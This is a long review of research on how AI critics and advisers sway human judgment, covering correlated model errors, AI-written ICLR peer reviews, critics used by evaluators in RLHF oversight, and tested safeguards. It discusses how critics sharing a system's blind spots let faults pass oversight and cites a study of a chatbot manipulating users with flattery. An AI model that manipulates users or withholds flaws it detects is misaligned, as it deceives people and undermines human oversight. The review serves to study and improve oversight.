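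In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

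That conclusion is too strong, because errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated whenever events surprise everyone. If something with a 20% chance happens, all sensible forecasters are far off in the same direction, even if they have never consulted each other. Spiro did not calculate how correlated human forecasters' errors were on the same questions, so the contrast may be much smaller than it looks. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

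Newer models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. An institution that upgrades all its systems may see fewer errors, but its systems may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

### Groups that gained, and players who became more alike

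Sharing an AI adviser has helped groups in some experiments. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 medical novices to recognise lung cancer and had each classify 30 scans. The AI classified 25 of them correctly. The researchers then combined the novices' answers into simulated three-person committees that decided by majority vote.

| AI assistance | Accuracy of individuals | Accuracy of committees | Committee accuracy lost to shared errors |
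|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| During the diagnoses | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |

The last column compares each committee with one whose members are just as accurate but make independent errors. Novices without AI tended to misread the same scans, so committees gained little from having three members. The AI corrected many of these shared mistakes, and when it was wrong, people disagreed with it two-thirds of the time. This resembles the panel whose judges share a fault that the AI lacks. Novices who had used the AI only in training lost slightly more accuracy to shared errors than those who had never used it, perhaps because they had all learned from the same annotated examples.

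In *AI-augmented predictions*, forecasters who used a strong language model were 24–28% more accurate than those who used a weaker model that gave no specific forecasts. The study found no consistent evidence that the strong model made the crowd's combined forecasts less accurate by reducing the diversity of individual predictions.

Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced the crowd on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but he found no reliable influence after accounting for movement toward the truth. This is weak evidence that the crowd was independent of the models, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the later forecasts from February 2023, when few forecasters could have been using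 ChatGPT for long.

The closest evidence on critics comes from chess. On the website Lichess, players can have an AI analyse a finished game to see how good each move was and what they should have played. The AI leaves all future decisions to the player. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 players for over five years. They found no average improvement from the feedback after accounting for motivated players seeking it more. But players who had used more feedback were more likely to repeat their recent openings (the first moves of a game), and openings across the site became less varied.

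Riedl and Bogert tested whether the feedback caused this by comparing the days before and after 42 updates to the site. They counted an update as related to AI if its release notes mentioned the word "analysis". Diversity fell by 0.14 standard deviations after those updates, which is only just statistically significant, and rose by 0.19 after the others. Playing similar openings is also not an error, since some openings are better than others. Still, the study suggests that an AI can make a whole population's choices less varied even if it only comments on finished work and doesn't measurably improve the average person.

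### Peer reviews that AI helped to write

Peer review depends on several researchers judging a paper separately. Two studies of the machine learning conference ICLR looked at what happens when some reviewers let an AI write part or all of their reviews. Because the AI did some or all of the writing, the effects they found are at the upper end of what AI feedback on a human-written review might do. When ICLR tested such feedback in 2025, reviewers' average scores did not detectably change.

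Russo and colleagues ran detection software on the 28,028 reviews at the 2024 conference and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them. Almost half of the papers received at least one AI-assisted review. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores in AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers.

To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers paired papers on similar topics with the same human scores. One paper in each pair also had an AI-assisted review, while the other had an additional human review instead. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. If the average effect applied to every paper with an AI-assisted review, it would account for about 110 acceptances. A conference with limited space might have rejected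 other papers to make room for them.

The comparison controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who use AI for a review may already be more lenient or less familiar with the subject. The software also couldn't be used to distinguish reviews the AI had only polished from those in which it had formed the opinion. The AI therefore may not have caused the 0.14-point difference, although papers with such reviewers benefited either way.

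For the 2026 conference, Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 reviews written entirely by people with about 9,000 written entirely by AI, on the same papers. Their abstract says that AI reviewers gave scores one point higher, but the averages they report are 4.43 for AI and 4.13 for people, a difference of 0.3 points. That is still about twice the gap in 2024, as one might expect if AI wrote whole reviews instead of parts of them.

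The AI reviews also judged papers by different criteria:

- Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research.
- AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to comment on whether a method would work at a larger scale.

A language model sorted the comments into these categories, and it may detect a criterion more easily when a comment uses the standard phrases of AI text. AI reviews are also longer, which could explain why they mention some criteria more often, but not why they mention clarity less often.

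The difference in criteria could matter more than the difference in scores as AI reviews become more common. If AI wrote every review and added 0.3 points to each, the ranking of the papers would stay the same. The extra points are unfair mainly when only some papers get them. But if every review gave less weight to clarity and relevance, the conference would select different papers, even if no reviewer made an obvious mistake.

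AI-written peer reviews were already common in 2026. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) found 15,899 reviews that appeared to be entirely AI-generated. He used his company's own detection software, which wrongly flagged almost none of the reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. Reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores on average. Emi infers that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, since average scores should stay the same if AI only reworded the reviewers' opinions. That is plausible, but the pattern could also arise if more lenient reviewers use AI more.

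One AI review among several human ones may still add a useful perspective. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites research in which 39% of GPT-4's points about ICLR papers overlapped with a human reviewer's, about the same as the overlap between two humans. A second AI review of the same paper probably adds much less, particularly if both come from the same model. If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and they are spread randomly across papers, about one in five papers with four reviews gets at least two AI reviews. The organisers would then have fewer than four independent opinions on such a paper, even though they would see four separate reviews.

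## AI critics that assist human evaluators

Companies that develop AI systems pay *evaluators*, people who rate or check work as part of oversight, to judge what those systems produce. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators score a system's answers and a second model learns to predict their scores. The developer then adjusts the system so its answers get higher predicted scores. Evaluators also check output before a company publishes it or approves a system for use.

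A wrong rating of an AI system's output can do more damage than a wrong decision on one benefits claim, because if evaluators regularly miss the same kind of fault, training rewards that fault and the system produces more of it. Evaluators also become more likely to miss faults as systems take on harder work. An evaluator may have to check several hundred lines of code, or a summary of a report she has no time to read. An AI critic can point her to the line she should check. Critics are used this way on the assumption that confirming a fault is easier than finding it.

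### Criticising the output or the evaluator's reasoning

Suppose a chatbot answers a medical question, and an evaluator rates the answer "accurate" because it cites a clinical trial. A critic of the output might point out that the trial tested a different dose. A critic of the evaluator's reasoning would read her justification and point out that she confirmed the trial exists but didn't check what it found. Both comments could lead her to the same correction, but only the critic of her reasoning comments on finished human work, which is what the European exemption describes.

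Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tested two kinds of AI criticism on a single paper that the ICLR conference had rejected. In one arrangement, ChatGPT critiqued the paper, and four people scored it with the critique available. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. In the other, ChatGPT critiqued the original reviewers' comments and inferred the score that each comment supported. It rated the comment behind the 3 as more consistent with a 6. The new scores may have varied less because the four people anchored on the same critique, but the study covered only one paper and had different people in each group, so it can only illustrate the two arrangements.

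The AI feedback that ICLR tested on its reviewers in 2025 was also criticism of the reviewers' reasoning. Research on evaluators of AI output has mostly tested criticism of the output, so the results below provide less evidence about criticism of the evaluators' reasoning.

### Early critique models

OpenAI did much of the early work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw its comments found about 50% more flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in computer code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people. Human reviewers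 who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. Both papers' main results concern the lists of flaws, so they don't show how often a critic causes an evaluator to abandon a correct verdict.

### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, measured in *Human-AI Complementarity* how accurately evaluators judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini were correct. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, was that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each of the 1,918 sentences, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. The evaluators were crowd workers without this training.

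The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for material on each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotes as evidence.
4. Explain whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

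The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and individual evaluators were right 75.1% of the time. But the AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. The researchers therefore accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave people the remaining 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the evaluators' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. That gain is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

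### Help when the AI was right and when it was wrong

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 difficult sentences, on which it was less reliable than people were. New groups of evaluators saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none. In the "debate" version, evaluators saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The table shows individual evaluators' accuracy with the main forms of help.

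| Help | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict only | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
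| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Evaluators who read a wrong verdict and its reasoning did worse than chance, while people without help were right more than 60% of the time on the same sentences. When the verdict was right, this help raised accuracy by about 15 points. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the AI had little influence.

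The researchers had repeatedly told participants that the AI's output could be misleading. They also reran part of the experiment with a bonus that doubled the pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. Even with the bonus, people who saw wrong verdicts with reasoning did clearly worse than those without help. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### What less leading help gave up

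Evaluators were misled less when the AI left the conclusion to them, but they sometimes benefited less too. Bare search results and debate did not clearly hurt evaluators when the AI was wrong or help them when it was right. Evaluators may have ignored them. The debate version contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and the researchers had not trained their model to argue both sides, so a better debate might have more effect.

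Selected evidence was the exception, giving evaluators just over half the benefit of the full explanation when the AI's verdict was right and doing no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find the right source and still misread it. For example, it might find a table of city populations and take a figure from the wrong year. An evaluator who sees only the table can pick the correct figure, but one who also reads a confident explanation may not check the table. The "wrong" cases in the results table are those where the AI's verdict was wrong, and the evidence in some of them may have been good.

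The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from wrong verdicts. Evidence was one of nine forms of help the experiment tested, and with that many comparisons, one may look successful by chance. Among people who could earn a bonus, its advantage shrank to 3.5 points, which could also be due to chance. Help that suits beginners can apparently hinder more experienced people. In a later round, the participants had more practice and got 74.1% of the difficult sentences right without help. Evidence made no clear difference, and the full output with verdict, reasoning and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

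None of the forms saved time either. Evaluators took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it.

These results cover sentences on which the AI was unsure. When it was confident, it was nearly always right. Across all the sentences, people with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone. The chatbot answers date from late 2023 and early 2024, and a fact-checker built on a current model would make fewer mistakes. But an organisation that divides the work this way will still send people the cases that are hard for its AI, however good the AI becomes.

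### Product ads with AI findings shown or hidden

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's AI system that turns a product's listing and photos into a 15-second video ad. The video models tend to introduce errors, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or a misplaced suitcase wheel. AI critics compare each scene with the catalogue photos and flag possible errors. A reviewer accepts or rejects each flag and adds anything the critics missed. The software copies accepted flags into the reviewer's own answer.

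With the AI's findings on the screen, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the 280 scenes in 60 ads. Two reviewers later checked the same ads with the findings hidden and marked it as wrong in 26% of scenes on average. This difference matters because the company's rules allow an ad to be rejected for one scene with a wrong product. The majority's marks would have led the company to reject 117 of the 120 ads reviewed with the findings shown.

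The comparison is slightly unfair because one figure is an average across reviewers and the other counts only the scenes that a majority marked. If two of three reviewers mark every scene and the third marks none, the average is 67% but the majority figure is 100%. If each of the three marks a different third of the scenes, the average is 33% and the majority figure is 0%. Some ads had only one reviewer, who counted as the majority.

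One reviewer saw the ads both with and without the findings, which allows a cleaner comparison. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. The review without findings came about two weeks later, so any memory of the findings should have made the gap smaller. The reviewer seemed to lose interest during that later review. The share of scenes marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. But in the first 20 ads, the reviewer had marked 61% of scenes with the findings shown, compared with 25% without them, so loss of interest explains only part of the gap.

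### Which figure was nearer the truth

Nobody established which of the 280 scenes showed the product incorrectly. The best available check is a set of 120 scenes from other ads, which people labelled before any of the AI critics existed. They marked 29 of the 120 scenes (24%) as wrong, which seems to support the reviewers who worked without the findings.

The labelled scenes are an imperfect guide to the 60 ads. The researchers note that the blind labellers "miss subtle defects", and the labelled set excludes 26 scenes on which the labellers' votes were split. The ads also probably contained more faults, since the AI critic for product errors flagged 68% of their scenes, compared with 47% of those in the labelled set.

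The critic's record on the labelled scenes allows two rough estimates for the 60 ads:

- **About 62% of scenes were wrong.** On the labelled set, the critic flagged 26 of 29 wrong scenes and 30 of 91 correct ones. If it did equally well on the 60 ads, about 62% of their scenes must have been wrong for it to flag 68%. Reviewers who saw the findings would then have been nearly right about the total.
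- **About a third were wrong.** On the labelled set, 46% of flagged scenes and 5% of unflagged ones were wrong. If those shares held for the 60 ads, about 33% of scenes were wrong, and the reviewers who saw the findings marked far too many.

The higher estimate makes the more natural assumption if the two sets differ only in how many faults they contain. But the sets also contain different products, and the critic may raise more false alarms about some products than others. Neither estimate is precise, because there are only 29 wrong scenes.

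The reviewers without findings don't look very reliable either. They marked the product as wrong in 33% and 19% of scenes, and their agreement statistic implies that only about 10% of scenes were marked by both, while about 42% were marked by at least one. They must have missed many errors, marked many correct scenes, or applied different standards. But the AI isn't clearly more reliable. It had flagged 74% of the scenes marked by the reviewer who had never seen the ads before, hardly more than the 68% it flagged overall.

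Reviewers who saw the findings agreed with 90% of the flags about garbled text on products but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings, and they rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation. The true share of wrong scenes was therefore probably above 26% and may have been below 58%. The findings clearly changed the reviewers' verdicts a lot, but the effect on accuracy is unknown and could be negative.

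### How often a critic has to be right

Whether a critic helps depends on how often it is right, how many errors it repairs and how many correct judgments it spoils. Suppose that:

- evaluators judge 70% of cases correctly without help;
- when the critic is right, it leads them to repair 30% of their errors;
- when the critic is wrong, it leads them to abandon 20% of their correct judgments.

A critic also counts as wrong if it finds no fault in a faulty output. Let c be the share of cases in which the critic is right, and assume that this is unrelated to whether the evaluator is right. The change in accuracy is then:

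change = c × 0.30 × 0.30 − (1 − c) × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.09c − 0.14(1 − c)

The critic has no net effect on these evaluators' accuracy when it is right in about 61% of cases (c = 0.14 / 0.23). A critic that is right in 55% of cases is better than a coin toss but makes them slightly less accurate. One that is right in 75% of cases raises their accuracy by about 3 points, and one that is right in 90% raises it by about 7.

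Evaluators make more correct judgments than errors, so the critic must be right more than 50% of the time to break even, although it corrects a larger share of their errors than it overturns of their correct judgments. For the same reason, better evaluators need a better critic. If the critic corrects and overturns judgments at the same rates, people who are right 90% of the time benefit only when it is right in at least 86% of cases, while people who are right half the time benefit when it is right in more than 40%. This may be why the fact-checker's full output harmed the more practised participants.

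The figures from the fact-checking experiment can replace the invented ones. With evidence, reasoning and a verdict from the AI, evaluators made about 51% fewer errors when it was right and about 27% fewer correct judgments when it was wrong. These are net effects, because the experiment compared groups and did not record anyone's initial judgment. At these rates, the AI must be right about 53% of the time to break even. It was right about 60.5% of the difficult sentences, so it was just good enough to help, which is consistent with the small and uncertain gain of 2.5 points.

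### When the critic shares the system's faults

An AI critic used for oversight often comes from the same company as the system it checks, and is sometimes built on the same model. The critic may therefore be least reliable on the faults the evaluator most needs to catch. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug because its training data contained the error, a critic trained on the same data will probably accept that dose.

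Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a system produces 800 sound outputs and 200 faulty ones, and evaluators without help judge 70% of each group correctly. They then get a critic that is right about 95% of the sound outputs but only 40% of the faulty ones, because it shares the system's blind spots. The repair and spoiling rates are still 30% and 20%.

| | Without critic | With critic |
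|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs approved, of 800 | 560 | 623 |
| Faulty outputs caught, of 200 | 140 | 130 |
| All outputs judged correctly | 70% | 75% |

The critic is right in 84% of all cases, above the break-even point of 61%, and evaluators become more accurate overall. But they let 70 faulty outputs through instead of 60. If the critic had been right about 80% of the faulty outputs, they would have let 51 through. A developer who tests a critic mainly on sound outputs could conclude that it improves oversight even though it leads evaluators to miss more faults.

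Using the same model as writer and critic also has an advantage. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could detect. A separate, weaker critic might miss some of those mistakes. But a shared model probably won't catch, as critic, the mistakes it can't detect as writer. It may also fail to report flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found signs that large models could detect that an answer was flawed but couldn't or didn't state the flaw. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a lack of criticism as strong evidence that an output is sound.

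The video ads show how an AI critic can fail to flag an error. To catch mispronounced words, Agarwaal and colleagues transcribed the narration with speech-to-text software and compared the transcript with the script. On lines that a listener had found faulty, two recent transcription models returned the script word for word in 30% and 46% of cases. Such software tends to write down the word that makes sense in the sentence, which is usually helpful but here hid the error. The researchers chose an alternative that returned the script word for word on only 6% of the faulty lines.

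An AI may also be too lenient about its own comments. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT check a critique it had written of a paper. ChatGPT found no problems with the critique and inferred a score of 8 for the paper, but the four people who used the critique gave the paper 5 or 6. ChatGPT had found at least one problem in each of the human reviewers' comments, though its own critique may have been better than theirs.

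In training, faults that both the critic and the evaluator miss earn high ratings, so the next version of the system is likely to produce more of them. If the developer builds the next critic from that version, the critic may be even less likely to flag them. Hiring more evaluators would do little to fix this if they all use the same critic, because their errors would no longer cancel out.

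## Tested safeguards and ways to measure influence

An organisation can change how its staff receive AI criticism, in the hope that they will follow good comments and reject bad ones. Researchers have tested many of these safeguards, but mostly on AI that gives answers rather than criticism. Nearly all of them take extra time. Some also cause under-reliance, where people reject good advice. This is easy to overlook because anything that discourages people from following the AI looks successful in a test that includes only wrong advice.

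### Making people think first

Having people judge before they see the AI's output weakens anchoring but has not reliably made them more accurate. Designers have therefore added features that require some thought, which researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. The software may delay the AI's answer, show it only on request, or ask the person why it could be wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early experiment, such features reduced over-reliance, especially among people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the features that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome.

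The test closest to criticism of finished work took place in a university course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four suggestions were sound. The others contained deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason each time.

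| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time of the other students | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

Requiring students to write reasons made them more selective, with no sign of under-reliance. Many reasons were thin, such as "worth adding" for a flawed suggestion, so slowing down may have helped more than analysis did. Whether the extra minutes are worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Here half the suggestions were flawed, and the requirement kept about 12 bad edits per 100 suggestions out of the drafts. If one suggestion in ten were flawed, it would keep out two or three per 100.

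Requiring people to respond doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices, such as which hotel to book, with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, including flattery. Without protection, they followed its steering 72% of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63%, which was not reliably lower than with no protection. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, so requiring a reply may not have weakened the warning. The reply may have failed to help because it took attention away from the conversation, whereas the students only had to assess the suggestions.

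*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment on mental health emergencies in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made people rely more on automation, and it lists "alert fatigue" among physicians as another risk. Officials who stop and think when they first see a prompt may soon start dismissing it automatically.

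### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

An AI critic could ask the official, "Did you count one payslip twice?" or tell her that the income is 1,150 euros. The question seems safer because she has to find the answer herself, and evaluators were misled less when the AI let them decide for themselves.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) compared eight styles of advice. In the study, 98 people judged 40 claims, such as that Phil Knight, a co-founder of Nike, created ASICS. They gave an initial answer, could request advice, and could then revise. One style of advice was the most relevant fact, and another was a question, such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" Overall, accuracy rose from 56% to 72%, but the questions brought no measurable improvement, even though people became more confident after them. People also took 18 seconds longer per claim with the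 questions than with the plain facts.

This test put the questions at a disadvantage, because the factual advice usually contained the answer and the questions didn't. Each style was also tested on a different set of five claims, so the claims may explain some of the difference. A question could work better if it is about a document the official has in front of her, since she can look up the answer.

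Leaving out the verdict can also change which mistakes people make while their accuracy stays the same. In Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could only explore evidence and uncertainties that the AI presented. The researchers calculated how much evidence people required before they said "yes". With H for the share of real themes a person recognises and F for the share of absent themes she wrongly reports:

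threshold c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, and a lower threshold c means that the person requires less evidence. Someone with H at 70% and F at 20% has a threshold of 0.16. If H rises to 80% and F to 30%, her threshold falls to −0.16. She now misses fewer themes but raises more false alarms, so she is right just as often as before when half of the themes are present.

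Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Compared with having no AI, getting a recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying "yes" by 0.19, and getting a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. With evidence but no recommendation, the threshold was only 0.09 lower, which could be due to chance. That group was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision versus 28.9 with the recommendation alone. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is small, so the evidence that leaving out the recommendation protects people is weaker than it looks. People without AI were also so reluctant to say "yes" that a lower threshold was not necessarily worse. In a benefits office, though, a threshold shift could replace wrongful payments with wrongful refusals without changing the overall error rate.

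Flags that describe a case without recommending an action have worked better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often when the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. When a biased AI gave descriptive flags instead, people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. This supports rules that favour flags over recommendations, but flags too weak to spread a bias may also be too weak to correct a mistake.

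### Showing the AI's reasoning

An official who can read the AI's reasoning should be able to notice what it overlooked. Chen, Gao and Liang tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), with 752 people who played hiring managers. For each applicant, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again.

For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI both had only ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit. They knew that the AI did not have this rating, which counted most in the formula that determined the correct decision. One group saw only the AI's recommendations, and the others also saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning.

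| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the information only they had, but those who saw the AI's reasoning gained 2 to 3 points less from it. Part of this shortfall arises because the reasoning had made people slightly more accurate in the first half, so they started from a higher level. The rest seems to come from misplaced trust. Neither judging first nor knowing exactly what the AI lacked prevented it.

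The reasoning in this experiment could be sound based on the facts it included but still lead to the wrong decision because a fact was missing, and careful reading would not reveal the omission. An official faces the same problem when an AI presents a tidy analysis of a claimant's old payslips, but the official has learned by phone that the employer has stopped paying wages.

Visible reasoning works better when people can check it against the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations improved accuracy on logic questions but not on a visual puzzle. In the visual puzzle, which had 27 participants, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, accuracy was 49% and only their confidence rose. On logic questions from the American law school admission test,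 people who saw just the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also read its explanation got 72.5% right. Those who read the explanation accepted more of the AI's correct answers, corrected more of its mistakes, and did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

An explanation that people can check is more useful than a long one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 301 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Giving only part of the explanation may help, because people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when people planned routes and corrected short texts.

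### Stating the AI's confidence

Showing an AI's confidence could help people see which of its comments need checking. This only works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people can judge the doubtful cases better than it can. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted confident recommendations more readily but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate, so such wording may replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

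Cohen and colleagues' experiment with logic questions is an example of this. People who saw the AI's probability for each option accepted 55% of its correct answers and corrected 35% of its mistakes. People who saw only its answer accepted 62.5% and corrected 27.5%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy was 47% with probabilities and 48.5% without. Each group had only 20 people, so this evidence is weak.

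More detailed confidence figures can have unintended effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some the uncertain words shaded red. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. The other two formats made people less sure of their own answers, and the scores for each step also led them to check fewer outside sources. No format reliably improved accuracy. People may have taken the scores to mean that someone had already checked the answers.

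### Assigning the AI to argue the other side

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people often do this badly because they struggle to defend a position they don't believe, and that the role can strain relations in a team. An AI can take the role instead. The same paper cites an experiment in which a language model challenged groups that were predicting risks, and improved their decisions under the right conditions.

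The results for individuals are modest. Sabouri and colleagues tested a style that defended the wrong answer with a plausible but misleading point, and people's accuracy still rose a little. Another style, which raised competing interpretations, did not reliably help, and participants ranked it among the worst. In the number puzzle described earlier, contradicting people's guesses helped them much less than showing them random examples.

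An AI critic that always objects will also object to correct judgments. Suppose the hypothetical evaluators from the section on oversight, who are right 70% of the time, faced such a critic. Per 100 judgments, they would correct 9 wrong ones and abandon 14 right ones, so their accuracy would fall by 5 points. They would benefit only if they abandoned fewer than 13% of their correct judgments instead of 20%. Staff should therefore know that the AI is instructed to disagree. They can then recognize that an objection alone is not evidence of a mistake and concentrate on whether its content is right.

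### Building a measurement into ordinary work

These experiments cannot tell a benefits office how its own critic affects its own staff. The office can find out by treating part of its normal work as an experiment:

1. The official records her conclusion, her confidence and her main reasons before she sees any AI output.
2. The software randomly assigns the case to AI criticism, to a second look without AI, or to no second look.
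3. If she looks at the case again, she records the same three things afterwards.
4. The office adds a few criticisms that it knows to be wrong.
5. Later, it establishes the correct answer for a random sample of cases from each group.

The official shouldn't know the assignment when she makes her initial judgment, or she may take less care with cases that the AI will check. The record of her confidence and reasons is meant to detect influence that leaves her conclusion unchanged, such as greater certainty after the AI agrees with her. The sample in the last step must be random rather than drawn from appeals. People appeal against refusals, so appeals reveal wrongful refusals but hardly ever wrongful payments.

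Withholding the AI from individual cases does not show whether officials have changed their initial judgments because they expect criticism, as the tennis umpires seem to have done. To measure that, the office could withhold the AI from some randomly chosen teams for a few months and compare their initial judgments with those of the other teams.

### Why some cases need a second look without AI

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of teaching videos, shows the problem with only comparing ratings before and after AI advice. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, on a scale from 1 to 5. They first rated the videos without AI, then saw an AI's score and explanation for each aspect and could revise their own scores. Where the researchers had left the AI's scores unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87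 to 0.73 points.

The AI may not account for all of this improvement. By the second round, the experts had more practice with the scale and another chance to notice their own mistakes, and no group rated the videos again without AI. Dong and colleagues therefore don't claim that the AI caused the improvement.

The second look itself may have led the experts to revise some ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the researchers had replaced the AI's score with a wrong one, compared with 17% where the AI was about right. Only about a sixth of the revisions on the altered items moved toward the wrong score and away from the correct one, so copying the AI can't easily explain all the others.

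Another problem is that a researcher decided the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, which favours the AI. Measured against several averages of the experts' first ratings instead, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points rather than 0.14. The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the AI helped, but people who see the same score tend to move closer together even if that score is wrong. In a benefits office, whoever decides the correct answers for such a test should not see the AI's criticism.

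### An example with invented numbers

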